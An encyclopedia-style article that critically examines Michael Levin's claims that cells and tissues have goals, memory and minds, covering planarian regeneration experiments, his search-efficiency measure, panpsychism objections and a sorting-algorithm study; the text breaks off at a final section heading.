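# Criticisms of Michael Levin's broad use of cognition and agency

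## What does Levin mean by saying that cells have goals and minds?

Michael Levin is a developmental and synthetic biologist at Tufts University who studies how cells build and repair bodies. Much of his work concerns bioelectric signalling, in which cells communicate through voltage differences and ion flows. This happens in skin and gut as well as in nerves. He is more widely known for concluding from this work that cells, tissues and much simpler systems have goals, memory and some degree of mind.

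Biologists and philosophers have criticized that conclusion. Some call it metaphor, or a new label for ordinary mechanism. Others think it leads to panpsychism, the view that mind or experience is a basic feature of everything physical. Critics also complain that Levin and his colleagues have oversold xenobots and anthrobots, the small moving constructs they make from frog and human cells. These charges are hard to judge without knowing what Levin means by "goal" and "mind", because he uses both words in an engineer's sense that most readers will not expect.

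### From feedback loops to minds everywhere

Levin works in basal cognition, the study of memory, learning and decision-making in systems without brains, such as single cells. *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (Levin, 2019) takes the word "goal" from cybernetics, the science of control and feedback. A control system, such as a thermostat, measures its current state, compares the measurement with a set point (the value it returns to after a disturbance), acts to shrink the difference, and measures again. Anything that runs this loop has a goal in Levin's sense, even if it has no awareness.

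Levin was interested in groups of cells, which seem to run such loops on quantities that no single cell has. An axolotl that loses a leg regrows it from wherever it was cut, and growth stops when the leg is complete. Levin's group made tadpoles with their eyes and jaws in the wrong places, and most still turned into largely normal frogs. The organs moved along paths not seen in ordinary tadpoles and stopped once the face was right. A single cell has no leg length or face layout, so Levin assigned the goal to the cells as a group. He defined a "Self" as any set of parts that works together towards a goal state.

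Levin applied this idea mainly to cancer. He argued that a cell that loses its electrical connections to its neighbours reverts from the body's goals to its own, which are to multiply and to move wherever conditions are best. He cited experiments in which lowering the membrane voltage of one group of cells turned pigment cells metastatic in genetically normal tadpoles, and others in which raising the voltage stopped human cancer genes from producing tumours. These results make a good case that voltage matters in cancer, but one can accept them without accepting that a tumour cell is a shrunken Self.

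The following year he made the argument to a general audience in the magazine Aeon, with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett was known for the "intentional stance", the practice of predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. In *Cognition all the way down*, Levin and Dennett (2020) complained that biologists say cells seek things, then dismiss the verb as a teaching aid. They compared this caution with behaviourism, the school of psychology that would not explain even human conduct by hopes or beliefs. They also rejected the idea that humans have real goals while everything else has only "as if" ones, in a passage that Mind Matters' *Are Our Minds Just an Extension of the Minds of Our Cells?* (2020) reprinted to attack it. But they did set limits, describing cells as "idiot savants" with no insight into their own talents, as quoted in a news brief, *Time to treat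 cells as agents with agendas* (2020).

Levin (2022) stated his view most fully in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)*, which presents a framework for judging by experiment how much mind a system has. He assumes that mind comes in degrees and that no material or origin is special, so a designed machine may qualify as well as an evolved animal. He supports the first assumption by arguing that evolution connects every clever animal to simpler ancestors by small steps. He also argues that engineers could build hybrids ranging from a human brain with a few electronic aids to a robot with a few cultured brain cells, and he sees no percentage of living tissue at which true cognition would begin. He concludes that biologists should drop the quotation marks when they write that a cell "knows" something.

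The hybrids make a sharp line hard to defend, but they don't show that nothing important changes from one end of the range to the other. Levin compares the line to legal adulthood, which begins at eighteen by convention, but a toddler and a forty-year-old differ a good deal wherever the law sets the age.

### The definitions

Levin gives his shortest definitions in the Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions*. An agent is a system that runs the control loop, in which it measures, compares the result with a set point and tries to reduce the error. A system has a goal whenever goal-based tools let an engineer predict and control it well. Intelligence is how well a system can reach its goals in some "problem space" despite obstacles and new circumstances, and it is always an observer's estimate.

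Levin thinks cells can also solve problems in spaces that aren't physical, such as the space of possible gene activity. For example, barium makes the heads of planarian flatworms burst, but the worms then regrow heads that barium does not harm. Relatively few genes change their activity in the process. Planarians never meet barium in the wild, so Levin counts this as cells solving a problem.

Cognition is the broadest of the four terms. Levin applies it to adaptive responses at every level of sophistication, up to and including self-reflection. According to the Levin Lab, a system's level of cognition is the highest level that is useful to attribute to it when trying to predict, control or communicate with it, which makes the level relative to the observer. More recently, in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) have looked for a measurable mark of the cognitive in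 how efficiently living systems search a problem space.

These definitions are not fully consistent. A bowling ball takes no measurements and has no set point, so it cannot be an agent. Yet Levin grants bowling balls "nano-goals", because a roller-coaster builder has to get the car up the hill but can leave the descent to the car. In 2022 he had denied that a thermos knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold, because thermodynamics explains a thermos as well as any theory of its mind could. The same reasoning implies that a bowling ball has no goals either. Levin holds both that usefulness decides whether a system has goals and that a kind of goal-directedness exists throughout physics, so a reader has to check which idea a given passage relies on.

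### Persuadability and the light cone

Levin compares systems in two ways. One, the axis of persuadability, orders them by what it takes to change their behaviour. A mechanical clock is at one end because its behaviour can be changed only by altering its parts. Humans are near the other end, since a good argument may be enough to change what they do.

A pigeon falls in between. Nobody knows how to make a pigeon tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts by controlling its neurons one at a time, but a trainer can teach it to do so with rewards, without knowing anything about neurons. A thermostat is closer to the clock, though its owner can change the set point without touching the wiring. Levin expects living tissue to lie further along this axis than biologists assume. He predicts that rewards and punishments could train tissue to build a particular structure, which his laboratory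 was still testing in 2022.

The cognitive light cone is the extent in space and time of the largest goal a system can pursue. The name comes from relativity, where a light cone contains the events that a signal could reach. A bacterium follows chemical gradients in its immediate surroundings and has almost no memory, so its cone is tiny. A dog remembers a great deal, but it cannot care about what will happen in the next town in two weeks. People plan decades ahead and sometimes for the whole planet.

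In Levin's scheme, only the size of a system's goals counts, not the range of its senses. Levin told Thought Economics that an individual cell's goals are things like its own metabolism and acidity. When cells join into an electrical network that builds a leg, the network has a far larger goal than any single cell does. The scheme is still more a diagram than a measurement. Levin calls it semi-quantitative, and in 2022 he listed better ways to quantify such abilities as future work.

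### The two-headed flatworm

The experiment that best explains why Levin talks this way uses flatworms called planarians. According to Scientific American, when someone tears one in half, the head end normally grows a new tail and the tail end grows a new head, and after a week there are two healthy worms. During regeneration, the cells exchange ions and small molecules through gap junctions, which are channels that connect the insides of neighboring cells. A standing pattern of voltage extends across the tissue, and Levin's group holds that this pattern controls how many heads a fragment grows.

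The researchers cut a worm and briefly exposed the fragment to a chemical that blocks gap junctions. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* reports that, in the species *Dugesia japonica*, this produced a worm with a head at each end. McCormick explains in *Does a Worm Have Thoughts?*, a profile of Levin for LIFE, that the second head is complete, with eyes and a brain. The researchers then cut off both heads and left the middle in plain water. It grew two heads again, and kept doing so in later rounds of cutting.

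Neither leftover drug nor a mutation seems a likely explanation. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies*, a study of another flatworm, notes that the blocker octanol is undetectable a few hours after washing and does not alter the worm's genetic sequence.

Ivermectin opens chloride channels, and under conditions where this lowers the voltage across the membranes, it also produces two-headed worms. A drug that raises the voltage produces worms with no head. Levin takes such results as evidence that the voltage pattern carries the instruction, whichever molecule produces the pattern. But drugs that act on serotonin, dopamine or acetylcholine pathways can also produce both outcomes, so changing the voltage directly is not the only way to cause them.

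Worms briefly treated with a gap junction blocker may regrow heads shaped like those of other species, but Levin reports that these heads eventually return to the shape normal for the worms' own species. Changes in the number of heads, however, last. This difference suggests that the tissue can hold some body plans stably and others only for a while.

Levin calls the two-headed state a rewritten "pattern memory". He reasons that regeneration stops when the body matches a certain plan, so the plan works as a set point, which is a goal in his sense. The blocker changed the plan but not the genome, much as turning a thermostat's dial changes its setting but not its wiring. The change lasted after the blocker was gone. Levin calls such a lasting trace of a past event in tissue a memory, and here the content of the memory is the goal. *Vertically- and horizontally-transmitted memories* uses the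 word in the same way, for any tissue that keeps a record of physiological experience in a stable change to its bioelectric circuits.

The experiment shows that a worm's body plan can be changed lastingly without changing its genes. It also gives the worm a memory in the sense that a computer chip has one, a comparison Levin himself makes. But it doesn't show whether the tissue represents a goal or merely contains a switch with more than one stable position, because either would produce two heads at every cut.

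### Four different claims

Arguments about Levin often mix up four claims that need separate evidence. The least disputed is that cells and tissues regulate themselves towards set points, which is textbook physiology for single cells. Levin asserts this in 2019 and in everything since. He is equally consistent in claiming that the vocabulary of cognitive science is useful for studying cells because it leads to experiments that researchers would not think of from chemistry alone. The Levin Lab defends this vocabulary by saying that "cognitive claims are just engineering protocol claims", a defence that needs to be examined separately.

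Both of these could be true even if cells had no minds. Levin conceded in 2022 that others can explore his hypotheses about bioelectric networks without accepting the "minds everywhere" part of his framework.

Levin does, however, accept that cells have cognition in the same sense as animals. The Aeon essay and the 2022 paper both take this position, and in a recent interview, IAI TV's *Michael Levin*, he said flatly that his group had "found memory and learning capacity in cells and tissues". This doesn't imply that cells have as much cognition as animals. The claim is also much milder than a critic is likely to assume if having cognition just means that a cognitive model gives the best prediction and control, since dogs would then have cognition only in that sense too. But Levin doesn't always keep to the milder claim. In 2022 he also wrote that such models succeed because they capture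 the "true features" of the systems they describe, which is a claim about the cells themselves as well as about which models are useful to biologists.

Levin's published statements about whether cells have experience have grown bolder. In his 2019 paper he made no claims about consciousness apart from a few closing remarks. *The beginnings of purpose* (2020), a blog post on the Aeon essay, reports that he and Dennett took care not to call simple systems conscious. By 2022 he was describing TAME as compatible with several views of consciousness, but he added that some degree of consciousness "has to be present very widely" among systems that build and maintain themselves. In his laboratory's FAQ he goes further, stating that each subunit of a larger Self has its own experience, though he says he has not solved the problem of why experience exists. In *Ingressing Minds* (2026), he now proposes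 that some minds are patterns in a non-physical "Platonic space", an idea that Quanta Magazine's *Does Behavior Emerge From Beyond the Physical World?* (2026) introduced as "a provocative theory from a provocative biologist". The objection that Levin attributes experience to cells therefore applies to his later writing but not to the 2019 paper.

### Who objects

According to the Levin Lab, the resistance comes from two opposite camps. Molecular biologists tend to like the language of engineering and computing but object when it becomes psychological, because they worry about applying mental terms to things that mechanistic accounts already describe well.

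Organicists, who hold that organisms are organised wholes that differ in kind from machines, have the opposite complaint. They welcome the extension of mind to cells but object that Levin's continuum also includes thermostats and clocks. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, for instance, treat agency as a major feature that distinguishes organisms from machines, a boundary that Levin wants to erase. Levin and Watson (2025), in *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down*, trace the disagreement between the camps to the old puzzle of how molecular mechanisms can add up to living things that pursue goals.

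Levin places his work in the organicist tradition but says that organicists don't follow their ideas to their conclusions. He writes that his 2026 theory contradicts long-held assumptions of both sides.

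## Is the talk of cells' goals more than a metaphor?

The molecular biologists object that "goal" and "memory" are new names for feedback control, which engineers and physiologists already understood. If they are right, biologists would lose nothing by going back to the old names.

### One worm, two vocabularies

Levin says that the drug that produced two-headed flatworms rewrote a memory. An engineer would say that it pushed the tissue's voltage from one stable pattern to another. Both descriptions fit the worms' repeated regrowth of two heads, and both predict that pushing the voltage back would restore one-headed worms.

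Worms that look normal but regenerate abnormally are a harder case for the critics. Chis-Ciure and Levin describe worms treated with an ionophore, a drug that carries ions across cell membranes. These worms have one head, and head genes are active only at that end, but their voltage pattern has changed, and they grow two heads if cut. Chis-Ciure and Levin call the pattern a "counterfactual" representation because it concerns a body that the worm doesn't have and will build only if injured. The result rules out the possibility that the voltage merely mirrors the present anatomy. But a set point can also be an instruction about a state that doesn't exist yet, as when someone turns up a thermostat in summer with the boiler off.

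The two vocabularies would no longer be interchangeable if a tissue could learn by association. An owner can reset a thermostat but cannot train it to link one stimulus with another. If someone trained a tissue this way, as Pavlov trained dogs to link a bell with food, a plain set-point account would need new parts to explain the result. Some of the evidence that Chis-Ciure and Levin cite for such learning comes from computer models of gene networks, in which stimulating two input nodes together lets one of them trigger a response alone. The evidence from living single cells is weaker. A 2021 review by Loy and colleagues found that experiments on associative learning in bacteria, *Paramecium* and slime moulds had clear limits and in part did not replicate. Chis-Ciure and Levin welcome the correction and remain optimistic.

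### Levin's defence

Levin's reply doesn't depend on any one of these results. He holds that all scientific frameworks are metaphors, including "machine", so calling a concept a metaphor is no criticism of it. He judges a concept by whether it leads to discoveries. He also thinks biologists suffer from "teleophobia", his word for an unwarranted fear of attributing too much purpose to a system. In *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin's New Paradigm Biology* (Footnotes2Plato, 2024), the philosopher Matthew Segall describes a conversation in which Levin warned him that people who misclassify a system may waste effort or commit a serious moral lapse.

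Some critics call it a category error to speak of memory in tissue, like asking what a number weighs. Levin answers that these categories don't come ready-made from nature. In his Noema essay, *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, he rejects the belief that "we can objectively and uniquely nail down what something is". One of his examples is orthopaedic surgery, which treats the body as a simple machine for some purposes but relies on its self-organisation for healing. Chis-Ciure and Levin add that a cognitive term is justified only if it is more productive for research than the conventional one.

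This is a good answer to the charge of a category mistake, because physicists stretched "force" and "energy" far beyond their everyday senses, and those uses are now accepted. But it also means Levin needs discoveries that the older vocabulary would not have produced.

### Extra eyes in frogs

The induction of eyes in frog embryos is a good candidate for a case where cells' goals are more than a metaphor, because researchers changed the cells' membrane voltage and the tissue organised the rest of the eye. Pai, Vandenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Neurally Derived Tissues in Xenopus laevis Embryos Exhibit a Consistent Bioelectrical Left-Right Asymmetry*, report that a strikingly negative voltage marks the cells that will form an eye, usually on the right side first. Introducing a channel that makes the voltage less negative on both sides mainly affected the right eye. *Genome‐wide analysis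 reveals conserved transcriptional responses downstream of resting potential change* recounts that Levin's group also used such channels to make well-formed extra eyes grow throughout the animal.

Plain control theory could have led to this experiment, and very nearly did. Levin's review *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* describes such voltage patterns as stores of "rough anatomical setpoints", and "setpoint" is an engineering term. Ordinary embryology would have been enough too. Once researchers know that a particular voltage marks the future eye, an obvious next step is to alter the voltage elsewhere and see whether an eye appears. In 1995, Walter Gehring's laboratory did the equivalent with a gene, and did not have to attribute goals to the tissue to get eyes on flies' legs and wings by switching the gene on in the wrong parts of the larvae.

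In the frog, the natural eye region has an unusually negative voltage, yet channels that make cells less negative can also produce eyes. So eye formation doesn't simply depend on shifting the voltage in one direction, and the exact voltage or the contrast with neighbouring cells may matter. This is a question about circuits that a control theorist could study as well as anyone.

Levin could fairly reply that the critics are judging with hindsight. His laboratory grew eyes by changing voltage, and a vocabulary that leads someone to try an experiment has some value. But most of the credit seems to belong to the conviction that voltage carries instructions, which a biologist can hold without thinking that cells have minds. The defence shows that the metaphor is respectable and perhaps productive, but not that anyone needed it.

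In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) take a middle position on treating cells and tissues as "agents with agendas". They write that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter and less computationally demanding than algorithmic ones, and can suggest hypotheses about how something works. They also warn about what such explanations may omit. Their position supports using goals as a useful shorthand, which is less than Levin wants.

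DiFrisco and Gawne are harsher, and in *Biological agency* they call the "agency perspective" in evolutionary biology theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. They are criticising a wider movement, whose members claim that neither bodily mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency. Their criticism applies only partly to Levin, because his control-loop definition of an agent is itself mechanistic and he has a research programme. In *DiFrisco and Gawne response*, the science writer Philip Ball accuses them in turn of a category error, because they treat agency as a rival to mechanistic explanation when it is a property whose mechanisms biologists can look for. Levin could say the same about goals, if he keeps to the modest sense of the word.

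### Jaeger's charge of inconsistency

Levin and Johannes Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher in Vienna, disagree about whether Levin does keep to it. Jaeger attacked him in a 2024 blog post called "Why TAME is lame". A participant in the forum thread *Where Does the Mind Start. Michael Levin offers some clarity* summarises the post as a charge of "motte and bailey", the tactic of making a bold claim and retreating to a safe one when challenged. On this account, Levin says that cells have minds and, when pressed, describes control loops. Segall instead took the post's basic complaint to be that Levin exaggerates the importance of bioelectric fields in development and especially in evolution.

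Levin's own writings are enough to test the charge that he shifts his position. His 2022 paper defends cognitive models both as useful and as capturing the "true features" of cells. Three years later, Chis-Ciure and Levin describe cognitive assessments as "not unique ground truth but observer-relative". These claims are hard to reconcile, but they suggest inconsistency more than evasion. Levin doesn't seem to be retreating under pressure, because he makes bold and modest claims in the same paper and has become bolder since the criticism began.

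Jaeger also alleges inconsistency in *How you think about minds influences how you view the world*, a conversation with Matthew Sheffield. He says that Levin ended up ascribing thought and experience to sorting algorithms, the short programs that put lists in order, and then proposed a Platonic realm of minds. He argues that anyone whose concepts lead to such conclusions should question the premises. He traces the problem to the assumption that minds are computation and calls the result "cargo cult philosophy".

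This argument persuades only people who find the conclusions absurd, and Levin doesn't. It also partly misstates his position, because in the Noema essay he denies that formal models fully describe what living things or computers can do. In Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), Jaeger similarly argues that a living system can always do something that its modellers left out. He and Levin disagree about whether this is also true of machines.

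### Agents that make themselves

Jaeger's own account of agency starts with how living things use energy. A candle flame or a hurricane takes in energy and dissipates it, whereas a living cell uses some of it to make and repair the parts that keep it going. Because the cell would cease to exist if it stopped this work, some things are good for it and others bad. Sugar therefore matters to a bacterium, though Jaeger doesn't suppose that bacteria think about it.

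Jaeger and colleagues (2024) argue that because organisms are limited and the world is full of potential meaning, an organism must pick out what is relevant to it before it can solve any problem. Jaeger contrasts this with chess, which has an astronomical number of positions but a defined set of legal moves in each. Outside such games, an organism's problems are not defined in advance, and Jaeger argues that working out what the problem is cannot be a computation.

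A thermostat fails this test, because it doesn't build itself and has nothing at stake. AI agents fail it too, in Jaeger's view. People supply their values through training data, training targets and prompts, so the agents can simulate judgement but cannot exercise it or take responsibility. He allows that someone might build a machine that can exercise judgement, but says it would need hardware that maintains and manufactures itself. His argument is about how AI agents are designed, so better performance would not refute it.

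Jaeger separates a bacterium from a thermostat because the bacterium makes itself. Levin's definition of an agent covers both and gives no reason to separate them, so Jaeger's account has a real advantage. But the objection removes only the thermostat end of Levin's continuum. Flatworms and frog embryos also make themselves, and Jaeger readily grants basic agency to bacteria and plants.

Jaeger also defends his concepts much as Levin does, telling Brain Inspired that he constructs them to be useful for the task he has in mind. He wants to understand how living things differ from machines, and a definition that groups bacteria with thermostats is useless for that. The same definition may work very well for Levin, who wants to get tissue to repair itself.

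Segall took Levin's side, with reservations. He thought Jaeger's tone was needlessly caustic and that the laboratory's results made the bioelectric thesis worth testing further. He also denied that Levin's experiments require any particular metaphysics. As Segall reads him, Levin attributes mind to a system only as a tool for making predictions, and says little in his published articles about the metaphysics behind it.

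Segall had already told Levin, in the conversation he published as *Taming the Technological Dragon, with Michael Levin* (2023), that Levin's work was freeing him from some philosophical commitments. But he wasn't sure whether Levin was asking him to accept that apparent machines are really mind-like or that living things are algorithms for engineers to hack. He also noticed that Levin moved, within one answer, from the ethics of relationships to maximising the efficiency of an interaction. Segall's defence was reasonable in 2024, but it is weaker now that Levin has published *Ingressing Minds*, which discusses metaphysics openly.

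### Scoring a worm against chance

If the level of cognition depends on the observer, two competent observers can assign different levels to the same cell and neither need be wrong. Critics can reasonably ask what anyone has measured in that case. Chis-Ciure and Levin's answer is a number called search efficiency, or K. They describe a problem as a set of possible states, the moves between them with their costs, the moves that physics forbids, a way of scoring states, and a limit on how far ahead the system looks. Then they compare the organism with a searcher that moves at random through the same space:

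K = log₁₀ (cost of random search ÷ cost of the organism's search)

A K of zero means that the organism does no better than chance, and each extra point means a tenfold saving.

Their simpler example is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that follows a chemical gradient towards food 100 micrometres away, about ten cell lengths. They estimate the time for a random walk by squaring the distance and dividing by the cell's random-motility coefficient, 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute, which gives 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They put the real journey at about 100 seconds, which is 150 to 200 times faster, so K is about 2.2 to 2.3. Another standard formula halves the random-walk time and lowers K to between 1.9 and 2.0, so the choice of formula matters little.

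The choice of distance matters more. If the food is ten times as far away and the amoeba can still follow the gradient at the same speed, its journey takes ten times as long, but the random walk takes a hundred times as long. K goes up by one point although the amoeba has done nothing cleverer. So K doesn't fully correct for the difficulty of the task, although Chis-Ciure and Levin say it does.

Lifeless things can also have a high K. By the same formula, a sodium ion drifting through water across a difference of five volts arrives about 200 times sooner than it would by diffusion alone. Its K is 2.3, as high as the amoeba's. A defender could reply that the ion has no goal, or that the electric field is part of the environment and should act on the random searcher too. Both replies are sensible, but they require deciding what counts as an agent before calculating K.

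The flatworm calculation, which concerns the worms that regrow barium-resistant heads, has a far more impressive result. The regrowth takes 37 days and changes about 2,700 gene transcripts. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that resistance requires the right change in ten of these genes together. They imagine 100,000 stem cells each trying one combination of ten every 30 hours. Trying every combination would take about 1.9 × 10²⁰ years, which gives a K of about 21. The number ten is an assumption, and the table shows how K changes when the same method uses smaller numbers.

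| Genes that must change together | Possible combinations | Time for random search | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (Chis-Ciure and Levin's figure) | 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.9 × 10²⁰ years | 21 |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 41 million years | 8.6 |
| 3 | 3.3 billion | 112 years | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3.6 million | 46 days | 0.1 |

If two genes are enough, the worm does about as well as chance. Chis-Ciure and Levin call their estimate conservative, but they give no evidence that the worm needs ten genes rather than two. They also report that blocking a single type of ion channel, TRPM, removes the resistance. This shows only that the channel is necessary, but it is hardly evidence that many genes are needed.

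The random baseline is a weak comparison, because no biologist thinks that worms try out genes at random. A more serious alternative is that barium happens to trigger an inherited response to disturbed ion balance, in which case K would be the same. The worms also lose their resistance after 30 days in fresh water, and a second dose of barium then destroys the head within 24 hours, so the resistance looks more like a temporary adjustment than a remembered solution.

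Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge much of this. They write that K is "only as good as the null model", and that for a piece of brain the answer would shift by orders of magnitude depending on whether the random walk ran through synapse strengths, firing rates or sequences of spikes. They rightly see it as a virtue that researchers who use K must declare such choices. K could be useful for comparing two strains of amoeba on the same task, but it gives no reason to rank the worm's 21 above the amoeba's 2.

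Jaeger would object to an earlier step in the method, the choice of problem. Chis-Ciure and Levin borrow the idea of a problem space from the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, and Jaeger blames that tradition for leaving this step out. Chis-Ciure and Levin say that organisms reshape their own problem spaces, and they count this as a mark of biological intelligence. But in both of their calculations, the researchers choose the space and hold it fixed.

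### What a representation would need

Chis-Ciure and Levin concede that a high K is not automatically cognition in the "thick" sense that the philosopher Fred Adams defends. Adams wrote in 2018, before Levin's main papers on the subject, and criticized claims about cells and plants generally. Chis-Ciure and Levin say he accuses people who make such claims of equivocating on words like "learning" and "memory". For Adams, cognition requires representations that are about something and can be false. They must also present a thing under one description and not another, as when someone knows Venus as the morning star but doesn't know that it is also the evening star.

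A 2022 critique by another philosopher, Carrie Figdor, applies more directly to Levin. Chis-Ciure and Levin say it calls into question an assumption he endorsed in a 2021 paper, that biologists can assign the same cognitive function to very different creatures. Figdor argues that a function belongs to the evolved structure that performs it, so functions with the same label may have evolved separately. Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that they build each problem space from measured properties of the species concerned. This bases their numbers on real organisms, but it doesn't show that an amoeba and a worm share a single trait called intelligence.

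Their reply to Adams rests on the flatworm with one head and a two-headed voltage pattern. The pattern does seem to be about the body that the worm will build if cut. They have a weaker case that it meets the requirement about descriptions, because a pattern can stand for a body that doesn't exist without presenting it under one description and not another. On falsehood, they point out that development sometimes goes wrong because tissue misreads a signal or a stored pattern, but a thermostat with a faulty sensor also goes wrong. So far they have shown only that the two-headed pattern is unusual. To satisfy Adams, they would have to show that it is mistaken about something.

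## Does the view lead to panpsychism or beyond physics?

Levin is willing to attribute goals even to a bowling ball. This invites the objection that if everything has goals, saying that something has them doesn't distinguish it from anything else. A biologist would then learn nothing about flatworms from the claim that they have goals.

Levin replies that mind comes in degrees, and writes in *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness* that the right question about it is "what kind and how much". Temperature is a fair parallel, since everything has one and measuring it is still informative because temperatures vary. But two people with thermometers will agree on the reading, and Levin has no comparable instrument for goals. His search-efficiency number K, for example, gives a drifting sodium ion the same score as an amoeba.

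A scale of degrees can also include zero. Levin refers to a ranking of behaviour that Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow published in 1943, in one of the founding papers of cybernetics. They attributed purpose only to active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy, and gave a thrown object as an example of passive behaviour. On their ranking, a target-seeking torpedo has a purpose but a bowling ball does not. Levin could accept this with little loss to his view, since none of his experiments depends on bowling balls having goals.

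### From egg to adult

Levin resists setting a zero point for mind because he sees nowhere to put it. Every adult with a mind began as a single fertilised egg. The embryo changes gradually, and no embryologist can point to a moment when chemistry stops and mind starts. Levin concludes that the egg already has some small degree of mind. He argues the same way from evolution, and that argument doesn't stop at the first cell, because the first cell also had simpler precursors.

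The last step of the argument is weak. A human heart starts to beat about three weeks after fertilisation. Its first contractions are feeble and irregular, and nobody can name the instant at which twitching becomes a heartbeat. Yet the fertilised egg has no heartbeat, not even a faint one, though it does have a small weight. The argument works only if mind is more like weight than like a heartbeat, and gradual development cannot show that, because both develop gradually.

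The same reasoning can also lead to the opposite conclusion. Someone who is sure that an egg has no mind could point out that there is no later moment when one appears, and conclude that adults have no minds either. Philosophers call this kind of argument a sorites, after the ancient puzzle about how many grains make a heap.

Levin has better evidence that an egg has goals than the lack of a sharp line in development. An egg regulates its own chemistry, so it runs control loops and has goals in his sense from the start. This would be true even if development had a sharp break. Nobody has comparable evidence about whether an egg experiences anything.

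### Goals without experience

A goal in Levin's sense requires no awareness, so a critic needs a further argument to get from "everything has goals" to the panpsychist claim that "everything feels."

Levin has taken that step himself, on other grounds. He says he is not a consciousness researcher and makes no strong claims on the subject, because it hardly affects his lab's experiments yet. In the same essay, he writes that consciousness "goes all the way down" and has effects in the world. Closer To Truth's *Levin's Ingressing Minds from Platonic Space* describes his theory as both dualist and panpsychist. Both labels fit, though Levin places experience in non-physical patterns hosted by matter, rather than in matter itself as panpsychists usually do.

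Levin thinks people should take seriously the idea that their organs are conscious, for the same reasons that they attribute consciousness to one another. People can't feel their livers being conscious, he says, but they can't feel other people being conscious either. This answers one objection but gives no reason to believe the claim. People usually credit one another with experience because they have similar brains, behave in similar ways and can describe what they feel. None of this applies to a liver, although Levin hopes to build interfaces through which organs could communicate.

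Panpsychists also have trouble explaining how many small minds combine into a large one. Levin now denies that small minds combine this way. He thinks a body contains a great many minds at once, perhaps only one of them on a human scale. This fits poorly with his 2019 account, in which cells that join an electrical network become a larger Self. If the larger mind doesn't consist of the smaller ones, joining the cells must do something else. Levin suggests that a high-level mind may need all the body's layers as its physical interface.

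Biologists have published direct criticism of the idea that cells are conscious, but it was not aimed at Levin. The psychologist Arthur Reber and the plant cell biologist František Baluška hold that every living cell is conscious. David Robinson, Lincoln Taiz and colleagues replied in EMBO Reports in 2024 that this theory lacks empirical evidence. Taiz, Robinson and others had argued in 2019 that plants neither have nor need consciousness.

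Levin wrote a paper with Baluška in 2016 about cognition in organisms without brains. The critics' complaint about experience applies to Levin's later statements about consciousness, but not to his claims about set points and tissue memory. It applies more strongly to him than to Reber and Baluška, because they limit consciousness to living cells and he extends it further.

### Numbers that sort themselves

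Levin has experimented on something that isn't alive. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) studied bubble sort, insertion sort and selection sort, three textbook methods for putting a list of numbers in order. They chose such short programs because a few lines of code cannot contain an undiscovered mechanism, as a cell always might.

Normally one program moves all the numbers. In this study, each of 100 numbers followed the rule separately. In the bubble version, a number swapped places with its left neighbour if that neighbour was larger, or with its right neighbour if that one was smaller. The researchers also "froze" up to three numbers, which then did not move when the rule required it. All three distributed versions ended with fewer errors than the ordinary ones. With three frozen numbers that others could still move, distributed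 bubble sort left an average of 2.64 numbers out of order.

The boldest claim concerns "delayed gratification", the ability to move away from a goal in order to reach it later. Zhang and colleagues first defined sortedness as the percentage of numbers that are larger than the number to their left. When sortedness fell and then rose again, they calculated:

delayed gratification = (rise − fall) ÷ fall

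Over 100 runs, the average for distributed bubble sort rose from 0.24 with no frozen numbers to 0.37 with three. For insertion sort it rose from 1.10 to 1.19, and selection sort showed no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues took the increases as evidence that the first two algorithms backtrack in response to obstacles rather than at random.

Most of the backtracking, however, happens when there are no obstacles. For example, in the list 2, 4, 1, 3, three numbers count as being in order (the first always does), so sortedness is 75 per cent. Bubble sort can swap the 4 and the 1, which gives 2, 1, 4, 3 and lowers sortedness to 50 per cent. Two more swaps sort the list. Sortedness fell by 25 points and then rose by 50, so delayed gratification is 1, even though there was no obstacle.

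Another common measure of disorder counts every pair of numbers in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours. The list above starts with three such pairs, and each swap removes exactly one. The same is true of every swap in distributed bubble and insertion sort, with or without frozen numbers, because a number only changes places with a neighbour when the two are in the wrong order. By this measure, disorder never increases in either algorithm. The appearance of patience therefore comes from the choice of measure, although frozen numbers do alter the dips in sortedness, which is a real if small result.

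Zhang and colleagues also found unexpected clustering when they mixed numbers that followed different rules. The share of neighbours following the same rule began and ended at about 0.5 but rose in between, even though the rules used no information about which rule a neighbour followed. As a control, the researchers ran mixtures in which the two supposedly different rules were identical.

| Mixture | Peak with different rules | Peak with identical rules | Difference |
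|---|---|---|---|
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.04 |

The effect is therefore smaller than a comparison with 0.5 suggests. Zhang and colleagues also concluded that differences in speed could account for the clustering. Selection sort needs about 1,100 swaps to order the list and the other two rules need well over 2,400, so numbers that follow the selection rule reach their places early and bunch together until the rest catch up. When the researchers allowed repeated values, so that bunches could survive in a sorted list, the two mixtures containing selection sort stayed clustered to the end, while clustering in the mixture of the two equally slow rules peaked early.

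Little criticism of the study has been published. In the forum post *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, vladiim relays an objection from the podcaster Brett Hall. Hall argues that a program that treats each number as a separate agent is no longer the classical algorithm, and that simple local rules have been known for decades to produce complex patterns. The objection is fair for the clustering, which requires the distributed version. But the researchers also measured delayed gratification in the ordinary versions, where the objection doesn't apply.

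### A space of patterns

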